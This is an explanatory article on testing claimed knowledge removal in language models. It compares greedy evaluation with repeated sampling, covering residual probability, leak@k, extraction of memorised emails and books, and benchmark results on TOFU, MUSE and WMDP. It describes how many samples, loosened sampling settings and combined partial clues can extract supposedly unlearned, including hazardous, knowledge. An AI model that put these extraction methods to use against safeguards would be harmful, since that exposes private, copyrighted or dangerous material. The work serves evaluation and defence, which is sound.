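# Residual probability and repeated sampling as a test of claimed knowledge removal in language models

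## Removing knowledge from a language model, and why repeated sampling matters

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it did not know some chosen material. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, mostly in response to privacy law, and have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models train on trillions of words and word fragments to predict how a text continues. The forget set is the data or questions whose content a developer wants removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data.

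The one sure way to remove knowledge from a model is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch without the forget set. Researchers use this retrained model as the standard for real ignorance of that data. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this exact unlearning and judge it too expensive to be practical, especially when requests keep coming. They give the example of two people who ask a company, 31 days apart, to delete their data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Each request has a 30-day deadline, so the company cannot delay the first and retrain once for both.

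Developers edit the finished model to remove a fact, and the edit is an approximation. It is hard to tell whether the edit worked, because a language model usually draws its answers at random. The fact may be missing from ten answers to the same question but appear once in ten thousand. Anyone who claims to have removed a fact has to decide how unlikely it must be to appear before it counts as gone.

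### Why developers remove knowledge, and how

Privacy is the oldest motive for removing knowledge from a language model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give the example of a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on the web may answer questions about this person, who may want that to stop. Copyright is another motive, since a model that reproduces protected text exposes its owner to lawsuits. The third is hazardous knowledge, which would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Developers usually guard against this by training the model to refuse, but the knowledge stays in the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore argue for unlearning, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still can't obtain the hazardous knowledge from it.

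How thoroughly knowledge must be removed depends on the reason for removing it. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues consider it enough to stop a model from outputting copyrighted text under standard conditions. For hazardous knowledge they call for true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a retrained model, and they found no method that reliably achieves it.

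Most methods lower the probability that the model assigns to the forget set. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. Used alone, gradient ascent can badly damage the model's other abilities, so a variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set, and negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. Other methods alter the model's internal representations, the values it computes between input and output. The method of Li and colleagues, now better known as RMU, pushes these values in a chosen direction when the text is hazardous and keeps them near their original values when it is harmless. Developers can also leave the data out of training, but users may put the knowledge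 back by training the model further, a weakness that edited models share.

When NPO lowers the probability of an answer's exact wording, it raises the probability of other outputs, because the probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one. This side effect matters for repeated sampling because, according to Shankar and colleagues, some of that probability goes to paraphrases of the same content.

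### From token probabilities to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It adds one token to the text, recomputes, and carries on until it produces an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways to turn probabilities into text, write in this form:

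P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose the answer to a question about an invented author takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95. The whole answer has probability 0.017, almost entirely because the first token is unlikely. Real unlearned models can show the same pattern. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) traced an answer whose first sensitive token was improbable, but once the model sampled it, the remaining tokens had high probability.

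Anyone with access to the token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of one exact string. It is much harder to find the probability that an answer reveals a fact in any wording. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that the possible answers soon outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, so in practice a tester can only sample answers and count how many reveal the fact.

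Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer, which may not be the most probable answer overall. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training text. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens correctly, but it missed the token after that, which ranked second, and the rest of the text diverged. A greedy test would therefore have recorded this text as not extractable. When the researchers drew each token at random from the 40 most probable, the model reproduced the full 50-token continuation with probability 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

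Chatbots mostly sample, for reasons of quality. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed that always chasing the most probable text makes long outputs bland and repetitive, while sampling from the full distribution makes them incoherent, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a real share of the probability. Two settings control the compromise. Temperature, T, divides every score before the conversion to probabilities:

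P(token) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. Lower values favour the leading tokens and, as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, sets all others to zero and rescales. (The p in its name has nothing to do with the residual probability p below.)

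Suppose that at some position a harmless token has probability 0.99 and the first token of a secret has 0.01. At temperature 0.5, the secret token's probability falls to about 0.0001, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 0.09. With top-p at 0.95 it falls to exactly zero, so no number of attempts will produce the token at that position. In tests with invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that top-p mattered more than temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leaks stayed nearly constant as the number of answers grew, even at temperature 1, whereas raising top-p to 1 produced leaks even at temperature 0.2. A claim of removal therefore holds only for the sampling settings that have been tested.

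Users cannot always choose those settings. OpenRouter, a reseller of model access, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores temperature and top-p. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 works. An outside tester cannot set the temperature to zero through such an interface, nor can an attacker raise it.

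### Three benchmarks

Most of the measurements in this field come from three sets of test questions.

TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, 4,000 pairs in all. Maini and colleagues had the model GPT-4 write the profiles from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. A tester trains an existing model further on all the profiles, then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the tester knows that the profiles are the model's only source of information about them. Producing a retrained model takes little compute, because the tester only has to repeat the short extra training without the chosen authors. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, still uses the benchmark.

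MUSE-News uses real BBC articles collected after August 2023, which Lee and colleagues divided at random, putting about 0.8 million tokens in the forget set. They test whether the model can continue an article word for word and whether it can answer questions about the content, scoring both by word overlap with the true text. One question is which new bus number will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland; the answer is 669. Reisizadeh and colleagues put it to several models. After unlearning with NPO, greedy decoding gave an irrelevant fragment about debris, but the most revealing of 64 sampled answers contained 669. The most revealing of 64 answers from the retrained model also contained 669, although that model had never trained on the article. Because 669 is close to 666, it is a plausible guess, so a leak (an answer that a stated test scores as revealing) does not always prove memory.

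WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, contains four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. Li and colleagues chose questions close to hazardous knowledge but left out the most sensitive parts, so the score measures that knowledge only indirectly. They hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not show the model could combine what it knows. They count 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public set. Multiple choice is poorly suited to repeated sampling. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and ten guesses have a 94% chance of including the right letter at least once, so a correct letter among many answers is no evidence of knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also removed the options and had another model judge the free-form answers. WMDP lacks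 a ready retrained model too, because making one would mean repeating the original training on filtered text.

### The chance of at least one leak

Fix a prompt and the decoding settings, and score every answer as a leak or not. The residual probability, p, is the chance that one sampled answer is a leak. A single answer stays clean with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, N answers all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

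P(at least one leak in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each answer has a probability p = 0.001 of leaking the knowledge, one answer will almost certainly not leak it, and ten answers will include a leak with probability just under 1%. At N = 1,000 answers the chance is 63%, and at N = 3,000 it is 95%. While N is far below 1/p, the chance is roughly N times p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. Beyond that, the chance rises more slowly towards 100%. Under greedy decoding p is either 0 or 1, so repeating the question gives the same result.

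The formula also runs backwards. To reach a chance q of at least one leak, an attacker needs

N ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

attempts, which for q = 0.95 and small p comes to about 3/p. A developer can start from the other end. To keep the chance of any leak below 1% against someone who draws 1,000 answers, p has to be below about one in 100,000.

Hayes and colleagues tested the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages with the model Pythia 6.9B. They computed p for each passage from the token probabilities, then generated 1,000 continuations, and the observed rates matched the formula. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that do not generate text from left to right. Independence here means that every attempt starts afresh from the same prompt. An attacker who rewords the question or continues the conversation samples from a different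 distribution, with a different p.

Requiring p to be exactly zero would usually be too strict. Converting scores to probabilities gives every token some positive chance, so unless top-p or a similar cut-off removes some tokens, every possible answer has a positive probability, even in a retrained model. When asked for the birth year of an author it has no data on, a retrained model will sometimes produce the right year. The threshold therefore has to be above zero, and the appropriate value depends on the attempt budget N and on what the attacker does with the answers.

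### What an attacker can do with many answers

The simplest approach is to wait for one leak, which the formula describes directly. Sometimes the text does harm just by appearing, as when a chatbot prints a stranger's address to someone who was not looking for it. Scholten and colleagues argue that for passwords, social security numbers or copyrighted text, leaks in a small fraction of answers can be as bad as leaks in most.

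An attacker can also combine partial clues. One answer about an invented author might give the right country, another the right decade of birth and a third the father's trade. Together they may identify the author, even if no single answer counts as a leak. The attacker can also count how often each town is mentioned. If the true birthplace appears in 3% of answers and no wrong one appears in more than 1%, a single answer reveals little, but a thousand answers contain about 30 mentions of the right town and 10 or fewer of any other. The formula misses this kind of gain because it only accounts for whether a leak has occurred.

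The attacker can also treat every answer as a candidate and check it. This requires a verifier, which is any means of telling a right answer from a wrong one. Without one, the attacker has a long list that contains the right answer but no way to identify it. Hayes and colleagues give phone and credit card numbers as examples of data that outsiders can verify by other means, so a correct answer on the hundredth try is as useful as one on the first. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the benefit of repeated sampling for an ordinary ability, solving real software problems. A coding model solved 15.9% of a set of these problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The paper found that such gains translate directly into better performance when a program can identify the correct answer, as in coding and formal proof.

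A tester can decide whether knowledge has been removed in four ways. The tester can run greedy decoding and accept removal if the model's most likely answer no longer contains the material. A stricter tester samples k answers and judges by the most revealing one, which the measure leak@k scores. A tester can also compare the model with a retrained one and accept removal if the two are statistically close, a condition that (ε, δ)-unlearning quantifies. Finally, the tester can measure how much an attacker learns from all N answers together and accept removal only if that total stays below a set amount.

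## Judging removal by the model's most likely answer

Most unlearning papers judge a model by its single most likely answer. Researchers ask the edited model each question about the forget set once, decode greedily and compare the result with the true answer. For TOFU, Maini and colleagues use ROUGE-L recall, the share of the true answer's words that the model's answer repeats in the same order. For WMDP, Li and colleagues compare the scores the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, without having it generate text, and count the highest as its choice. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

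Papers from 2026 still judge removal by the model's most likely answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) takes the option with the highest probability and treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, while *UnlearningSoup* (2026) reports accuracy on WMDP and word overlap on MUSE. Greedy decoding is also the most common way to measure how much training text a model has memorised, in research and in technical reports for new models, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

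### The case for one answer per question

The simplest argument for greedy testing is that it requires far fewer answers. TOFU's largest task covers 20 authors and 400 questions, so a greedy test needs 400 answers, while a test with 1,024 samples per question needs about 410,000. People who develop unlearning methods run such tests repeatedly. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods and allowed each 27 trial runs to find good settings, which makes 216 models. Testing them all greedily takes 86,400 answers, while drawing 1,024 samples per question would take about 88 million. Multiple choice takes even less computation because the model only has to predict one token per question. Li and colleagues chose the format so that other researchers could measure hazardous knowledge automatically and build on the results.

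A greedy test is also easy to reproduce. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), a benchmark from outside unlearning, sets the temperature to zero so that differences in score mainly reflect the models rather than random sampling. *EVALOOOP* (2025), which counts how many rounds of a repeated coding task a model can sustain, tested 13 models with both greedy decoding and sampling. The averages were 6.38 and 6.37 rounds, so the benchmark uses greedy decoding. The paper suggests that code leaves little freedom in the choice of tokens, so the most probable token is often the best one. Questions about an author's life leave more freedom, and an average over models does not measure how often rare answers occur.

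Even at temperature zero, results can vary. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers because of how the server grouped requests into batches. Software that removes this effect made all 1,000 answers identical, but such settings slow the server by about a third. *GYROval* also cites a statistical objection from Miller. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely answer, so a model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time when sampled scores 100% on it. In one worked example, moving from temperature 1 to 0 raised the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4 and the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

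These errors may not matter much when comparing methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue against relying on greedy tests, but grant that such tests are convenient and make for fair comparison. When the researchers sampled many answers instead, the ranking of methods stayed the same in almost all their experiments. A greedy test is therefore usually enough to tell which of two methods removes more knowledge, but the ranking can't show whether either removes enough.

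To test the scores themselves, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's forget set, in varied formats, and 30 on similar data without those facts. They then measured how well each score separated the two groups. With ROUGE, a model that had the knowledge outscored one that lacked it 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two other scores did better without any sampling. Extraction strength, which depends on how much of the true answer the model must see before it completes the rest, reached 92%, and the truth ratio reached 95%. Maini and colleagues introduced the truth ratio because they thought word overlap gave an incomplete picture. It divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, so it can show that the right answer is still more probable than the wrong ones after the model has stopped writing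 it.

Some of the weakness of the usual test can therefore be fixed with little effort. But the models in this comparison had either learned the facts or not. Unlearned models are harder to test, because someone has deliberately changed them so that the right answer is no longer the most likely one.

Checking only the most likely answer may be good enough for a claim about normal use, such as a promise not to reproduce a protected text. Maini and colleagues chose questions and answers because that is how most people use language models, and most people ask a question once. If one answer in a thousand leaks, 999 of every 1,000 people who ask will not see the leak. But this assumes that leaks are rare whenever the greedy answer is clean, which is not always true. The training text that Pythia 12B failed to reproduce under greedy decoding appeared in about one sample in six.

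A company that hosts a model can make the greedy test exact by serving greedy answers to everyone, because users would then see what the tester saw, however often they asked. Current hosts fix the settings, but not at greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request changes temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens). *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reports a fixed temperature of 1, which also rules out greedy decoding. Fixed settings make the tester's job easier because there is only one configuration to test, but for these hosts that means testing sampled answers.

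### Multiple-choice accuracy near chance

Multiple choice can detect remaining knowledge that a greedy free-text answer misses. In free text, the right answer doesn't appear if any other wording is more probable, including a refusal or nonsense. With four options, it only has to be more probable than the other three. If the edit leaves even a slight tendency toward the right answers, accuracy over a thousand questions should rise above 25%.

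Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on computer security, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public questions as a proxy.

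They conceded that accuracy alone cannot show full removal, because a model may hold knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. So they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option from the model's internal values, and the classifier did only slightly better than chance.

Still, 29.3% is slightly above chance. With well over a thousand questions, a model guessing at random would score between about 22.5% and 27.5% in 19 tests out of 20. Either some knowledge remained or the wording of the options made the right answers easier to guess.

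A score near 25% can also overstate how precisely a method worked. WMDP comes with a collection of texts to unlearn, on the assumption that a model without them would do little better than guess. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether distinctive words from the right answers occur anywhere in those texts. It found at least one match for only 46.1% of computer security questions and for 92.9% of biology questions, but many of the matches in both subjects were accidental. A model that had never seen the texts could probably answer many of the questions from other knowledge, so lowering a model's score to 25% means removing more than what the texts contain, or damaging its ability to answer.

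Reisizadeh and colleagues found damage of this kind after unlearning with NPO. The model scored 26% under greedy decoding, and its score stayed there no matter how many answers they sampled, so the greedy test seems to have judged removal correctly. But the model chose a fifth option, an apology for not knowing, more than 90% of the time when they added it, and it produced gibberish when asked to answer in its own words. A model in this state doesn't leak the removed knowledge, but it is also of little use on the subject.

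### A test with 1,024 answers per question

Scholten and colleagues presented a direct test of greedy evaluation at ICLR 2025. They compared four unlearning methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU) on the small model Phi-1.5, using TOFU's questions about invented authors. For each question they sampled 1,024 answers of 64 tokens with top-p at 0.9, then compared the ROUGE-L scores of these answers with that of the greedy answer.

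On a single TOFU question, Scholten and colleagues found that methods with identical greedy scores differed widely in how much the scores of their sampled answers varied. A greedy score of 0.3 could come from a model whose every answer scores about 0.3, or from one whose answers range from almost no match to a near-complete match. Asking many times would reveal much more from the second model than from the first. Because the comparison covers only one question, it shows that greedy scores can hide such differences but not how often they do.

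One result across the benchmark supports judging removal by the model's most likely (greedy) answer. Gradient ascent had a greedy score of 0.32 and GradDiff had 0.33, and for both methods the average score over sampled answers matched the greedy score. The greedy test therefore correctly estimated the expected leakage to a person who asks once. This match is not a general rule, because when the researchers put a harmful request to three models that had not undergone unlearning, the sampled answers were on average more toxic than the greedy one.

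Individual answers from both methods also varied considerably around the average. Scholten and colleagues read this as substantial leakage, but that reading may be too strong, because some of the variation will be in harmless wording. TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words contain the secret, and Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that ROUGE can give a high score to an answer that gets the fact wrong.

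Their other experiment avoided this problem by counting an answer as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. It tested a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had edited to forget the Harry Potter books. The greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but with sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability, calculated at 99% confidence, was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

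A small sample alone can make an upper bound high, but with 1,024 answers the bound is only about two percentage points above the observed rate. So roughly 8% or more of the answers to those questions contained the keyword. At 8%, one user in twelve would see a leak on the first try, and someone who asked ten times would have a 57% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks this common also weaken the argument from ordinary use. The experiment lacks a comparison with a model that never saw the books, which would show how many of the keywords were lucky guesses.

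### Making the answers less random

If a model's answers barely vary, the greedy answer represents nearly all of them, so checking that answer alone becomes an accurate test. Scholten and colleagues tried to reduce variation in answers on the forget set while leaving other answers free to vary. Their method changes both training and decoding.

The training part uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

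entropy = − sum of q × log(q) over all tokens,

where q is the probability of each token. With two equally likely tokens the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, it falls to 0.06. The researchers average this over the tokens of an answer and add it to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = unlearning loss + λf × entropy on the forget set + λr × entropy on the retain set.

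The first term is the unlearning loss, which lowers the probability of the right answer. Here it is NPO, though any other method would fit. The weight λf is positive, so training also lowers the entropy on the forget set and concentrates the probability on fewer answers. The weight λr is slightly negative, which rewards variety on the retain set and keeps the whole model from becoming repetitive. The entropy term does not depend on what an answer contains. If the unlearning loss has failed and the secret is still the most likely answer, lower entropy will make it even more likely.

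The decoding part changes the temperature while the model writes. It averages the probability of the most likely token at each position over the answer. If the average exceeds 0.9, it sets the temperature to zero, so a secret token with a remaining probability of 0.01 cannot appear. The researchers chose 0.9 because the models' average confidence had stayed well below it during ordinary training. The entropy term raises confidence on the forget set and leaves it largely unchanged on the retain set, so questions about the forgotten authors should trigger the switch and other questions should not.

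In tests on TOFU, the spread of scores on the forget set shrank towards zero as λf increased. The greedy score changed little, from 0.22 with NPO alone to 0.20 with the full remedy, so a greedy test would not have shown most of the improvement.

The entropy term can reduce the variety of a model's answers. Scholten and colleagues measured this on questions about real authors and world facts by checking how much a model's answers to the same question overlap. With λf at 1 and no reward for variety on the retain set, answers became more alike than under plain NPO. Making λr more negative restored the variety and eventually raised it above that of plain NPO. Lowering the temperature for every question would also reduce leaks, but it would make all answers more uniform. The entropy term had little effect on TOFU's utility score, which showed no consistent decline. The largest drop between no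 entropy term and the strongest one was from 0.503 to 0.469.

The loss of variety on the forget set is deliberate, but Reisizadeh and colleagues object to it. In their view, a properly unlearned model should give diverse answers without ever producing the sensitive tokens. An answer that hardly ever changes could also reveal to an attacker that the question belongs to the forget set. NPO with the entropy term still leaked when they later tested it under unrestricted sampling.

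## Judging removal by the worst of many answers

A stricter tester draws many answers to each question and rejects the claim of removal if any answer reveals the supposedly removed knowledge, because one such answer is enough to expose it. The number of answers should match what an attacker, or a large group of ordinary users, could realistically draw.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a clean greedy answer gives little assurance that a model won't leak when asked repeatedly. They tested a model unlearned with NPO on TOFU's 400 forget questions, and 81% of its greedy answers were clean. When they sampled answers to the questions in that 81%, an average of 10.7% leaked. For the 19% of questions that had leaked under greedy decoding, only 62.4% of sampled answers leaked. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average leakage over all questions rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%. A tester comparing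 just the averages would have concluded that sampling hardly mattered.

### Counting attempts at memorised text

The idea of counting attempts comes from research on memorisation, which measures how much training text a model can reproduce. Hayes and colleagues split a training text into a prefix, which they give to the model, and a suffix, which the model has to reproduce exactly. They call the text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples include the suffix at least once with probability p or more. Here p is the chance of success that the tester requires, and p_z is the residual probability, the chance that a single sample reproduces the suffix. The earlier formula for the number of attempts then becomes n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

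For the passage that Pythia 12B reproduced in 16.2% of samples but not with greedy decoding, four samples give a better than even chance of at least one copy, 14 give at least 90%, and 40 give at least 99.9%. The older greedy test is the special case in which both n and p equal 1. Computing p_z takes only one pass through the text, so the new measure needs no more computation than the old one.

Hayes and colleagues applied it to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from the model with 2.8 billion parameters and 3.07% from the one with 12 billion. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens and no limit on attempts, the rates reached 9.04% and 16.07%. These are the maximum rates for this sampling method, because a text that needs a token outside the top 40 can never appear. Larger models also needed fewer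 samples to exceed their greedy rates. At p = 0.9, the model with one billion parameters needed 150 samples per email, and the 12-billion model needed 40. Phone numbers that occurred more often in the training data were easier to extract, and the gap between sampling and greedy decoding was wider for them.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If a model reproduces a text under greedy decoding but in only 30% of samples, the greedy test counts it as extracted every time. For the 2.8-billion model, a tester requiring near-certain success (p = 0.999) needed more than 169 samples before the extraction rate approached the greedy one. At p = 0.5, the tester still needed more than 17 samples. Someone who can ask only a few times may therefore extract less from a model than its greedy score suggests.

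With enough attempts, a model might also produce the right text by luck. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails the model had never trained on. At p = 0.9 and 500,000 samples each, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 4.4% for the training emails. Luck has little effect here because the model has to match 50 tokens exactly. It has a much larger effect when the secret is a birth year or a home town, as in most tests of unlearning.

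Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no values for n and p, since a risk that is acceptable for a stock phrase may be unacceptable for personal data. They suggest setting n above the number of attempts an attacker can make, which a provider can cap by limiting requests. The choice of values can determine whether greedy decoding overstates or understates the risk. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, built the measure into an auditing tool at Meta and tried it on Pythia 12B with their own selection of Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 4.5% of the emails. Under sampling, that was more than the 1.4% with a p_z above one half, but less than the 6.8% with a p_z above one in a hundred.

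Greedy decoding narrowly fails to reproduce much memorised text. Chen and Shokri report in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026) that models have memorised about 90% of training sequences only partly, so the correct token ranks just below the top at some positions. Architecture also affects leakage. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that models that fill in masked words in any order leak much less personal data than models that write from left to right.

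### Measuring whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used p_z to map the memorised parts of 200 books in 14 models. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. A passage counted as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, or one sample in a thousand. They measured coverage as the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extractable passage.

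Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, from which about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel was extractable. Coverage was still 91% when the researchers raised the threshold to 1%, and it was 43% at a threshold of 50%. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, coverage stayed below 0.4% in every model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contains both books. An average over a large forget set can therefore look reassuring even when the model retains almost all of one item.

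The 0.1% threshold was far above the probabilities expected from chance. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. In one novel, divided into about 62,000 windows, the most probable passage other than the copyright notice and popular quotations had roughly a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. For long exact passages, a tester could set a much lower threshold and still distinguish memorization from chance.

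It is less clear whether one copy in a thousand samples matters in practice. Cooper and colleagues treat 0.1% as scientific evidence of memorisation, but they accept that the practical risk may be limited if a single copy takes thousands of prompts. They give two reasons why counting prompts can understate the risk. First, deterministic decoding methods that look further ahead than greedy decoding can often produce such passages, nearly word for word, at the first attempt. With one of these methods, they regenerated almost the entire Harry Potter novel from its first few words. Second, a popular model receives many prompts even without an attacker. If a million users entered the same prefix, a passage with p_z = 0.1% would appear about a thousand times.

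### How leak@k works

An exact match is too narrow a test for unlearning, because a model can reveal a fact in many different wordings. Reisizadeh and colleagues presented a more flexible measure, leak@k, at the conference ICML 2026. They score each answer between 0 and 1 for how much it reveals, and define

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k),

where S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independently sampled answers to one question. The final figure is an average over all questions.

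The tester chooses how to score each answer. On TOFU the researchers used an entailment score, which is 1 if a separate language model classifies the answer as implying the true one and 0 otherwise. With this score, leak@k is the expected share of questions on which at least one of k answers leaks. When a model wrote that an author of historical fiction "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", the answer scored 0.8 on ROUGE and 0 on entailment.

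A tester could draw k answers and keep the highest score, but the result would depend heavily on luck. The researchers instead drew n = 200 answers per question and averaged the highest score over every possible set of k answers. Suppose a tester draws five answers with scores 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and wants to estimate leak@2. There are ten pairs. The highest score is 1 in four of them, 0.5 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, so the estimate is (4 + 1.5 + 0.4 + 0) / 10 = 0.59. Both methods give the right value on average, but averaging over all sets reduces the noise.

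With a score of 0 or 1, the estimate has a simple form. If c of the n answers leak, it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One leak among 200 answers gives an estimated leak@128 of 0.64, two leaks give 0.87, and none gives 0. The figure for a single question is therefore crude, since one lucky or unlucky draw can change it a great deal. Over 400 questions the luck evens out. When the researchers repeated an entire TOFU evaluation 25 times, leak@128 averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of only 0.007.

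Taking the highest score also magnifies the scorer's mistakes. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers has a 72% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 128. As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade TOFU answers, and the pattern closely matched that of the entailment score. The rise in leakage is therefore unlikely to come from one faulty scorer, but the check doesn't measure how often both scorers are wrong.

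With a small model, generating all 80,000 TOFU answers took ten minutes and scoring them took half an hour, which weakens the argument that only greedy tests are fast enough to be practical.

### Leakage from unlearned models

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, at temperature 1 and with top-p at 1, which excludes no tokens. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that prioritises one of the two training goals, forgetting and retaining, instead of adding them together. LoUK is another recent unlearning method. PMC, from Scholten and colleagues, repeatedly trains the model on its own answers that a preference model favours. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own defence. The last column gives the average entailment score on the retain set, where higher is better.

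| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 | Growth rate γ | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.359 | 0.369 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.293 | 0.364 |
| NPO with entropy term | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.229 | 0.377 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.223 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.135 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | 0.141 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.027 | 0.235 |
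| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.397 |

With NPO, one sampled answer leaks on about a fifth of the questions, but the worst of 128 leaks on about three quarters. Some of these leaks are lucky guesses, since even the retrained model reaches 0.622 at k = 128. The model leaked slightly more with the entropy term than with plain NPO, but the test kept the temperature fixed, so it did not cover the decoding half of Scholten and colleagues' remedy.

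The growth rate γ summarises how quickly leakage rises with k. The researchers fit the curve

L_k = 1 − (1 − L_1) k^(−γ),

where L_k is leak@k. The quantity 1 − L_k is the share that has not yet leaked, and every doubling of k multiplies it by 2^(−γ). For NPO that factor is 0.86, so each doubling removes about 14% of what was still safe. For BLUR-NPO it is 0.91. A good method should have both a low L_1 and a low γ.

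A single rate does not describe every model well. LoUK starts with half the leakage of BLUR-NPO and has nearly the same γ, yet it leaks more at k = 128. Its fitted curve overestimates leakage at k = 8 (0.29 versus a measured 0.204) and underestimates it at k = 128 (0.52 versus 0.602), so extending the curve to larger k would probably understate the leakage.

On MUSE-News, the researchers used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and scored how many words of the short true answer appeared in the model's answer. Unlearning clearly reduced leakage in single answers but barely reduced it in the worst of many. NPO lowered leak@1 from 0.38 to 0.23, but leak@128 only from 0.97 to 0.94. BLUR-NPO did better, lowering them to 0.12 and 0.79.

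The results on WMDP's biology questions depended on the unlearning method. When the model had to answer in its own words, RMU leaked almost nothing with temperature and top-p both at 0.2, but leakage rose clearly with k when both were at 1. The NPO model produced gibberish and leaked nothing at any setting, so it would rank best by leak@k alone. A low leak@k is therefore weak evidence of successful unlearning unless the model also scores well on the retain set.

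### Results that favour simpler tests

The methods mostly kept their ranking, which is one of two findings here that support relying on greedy tests. In the TOFU table, only LoUK and BLUR-NPO swap places between k = 1 and k = 128.

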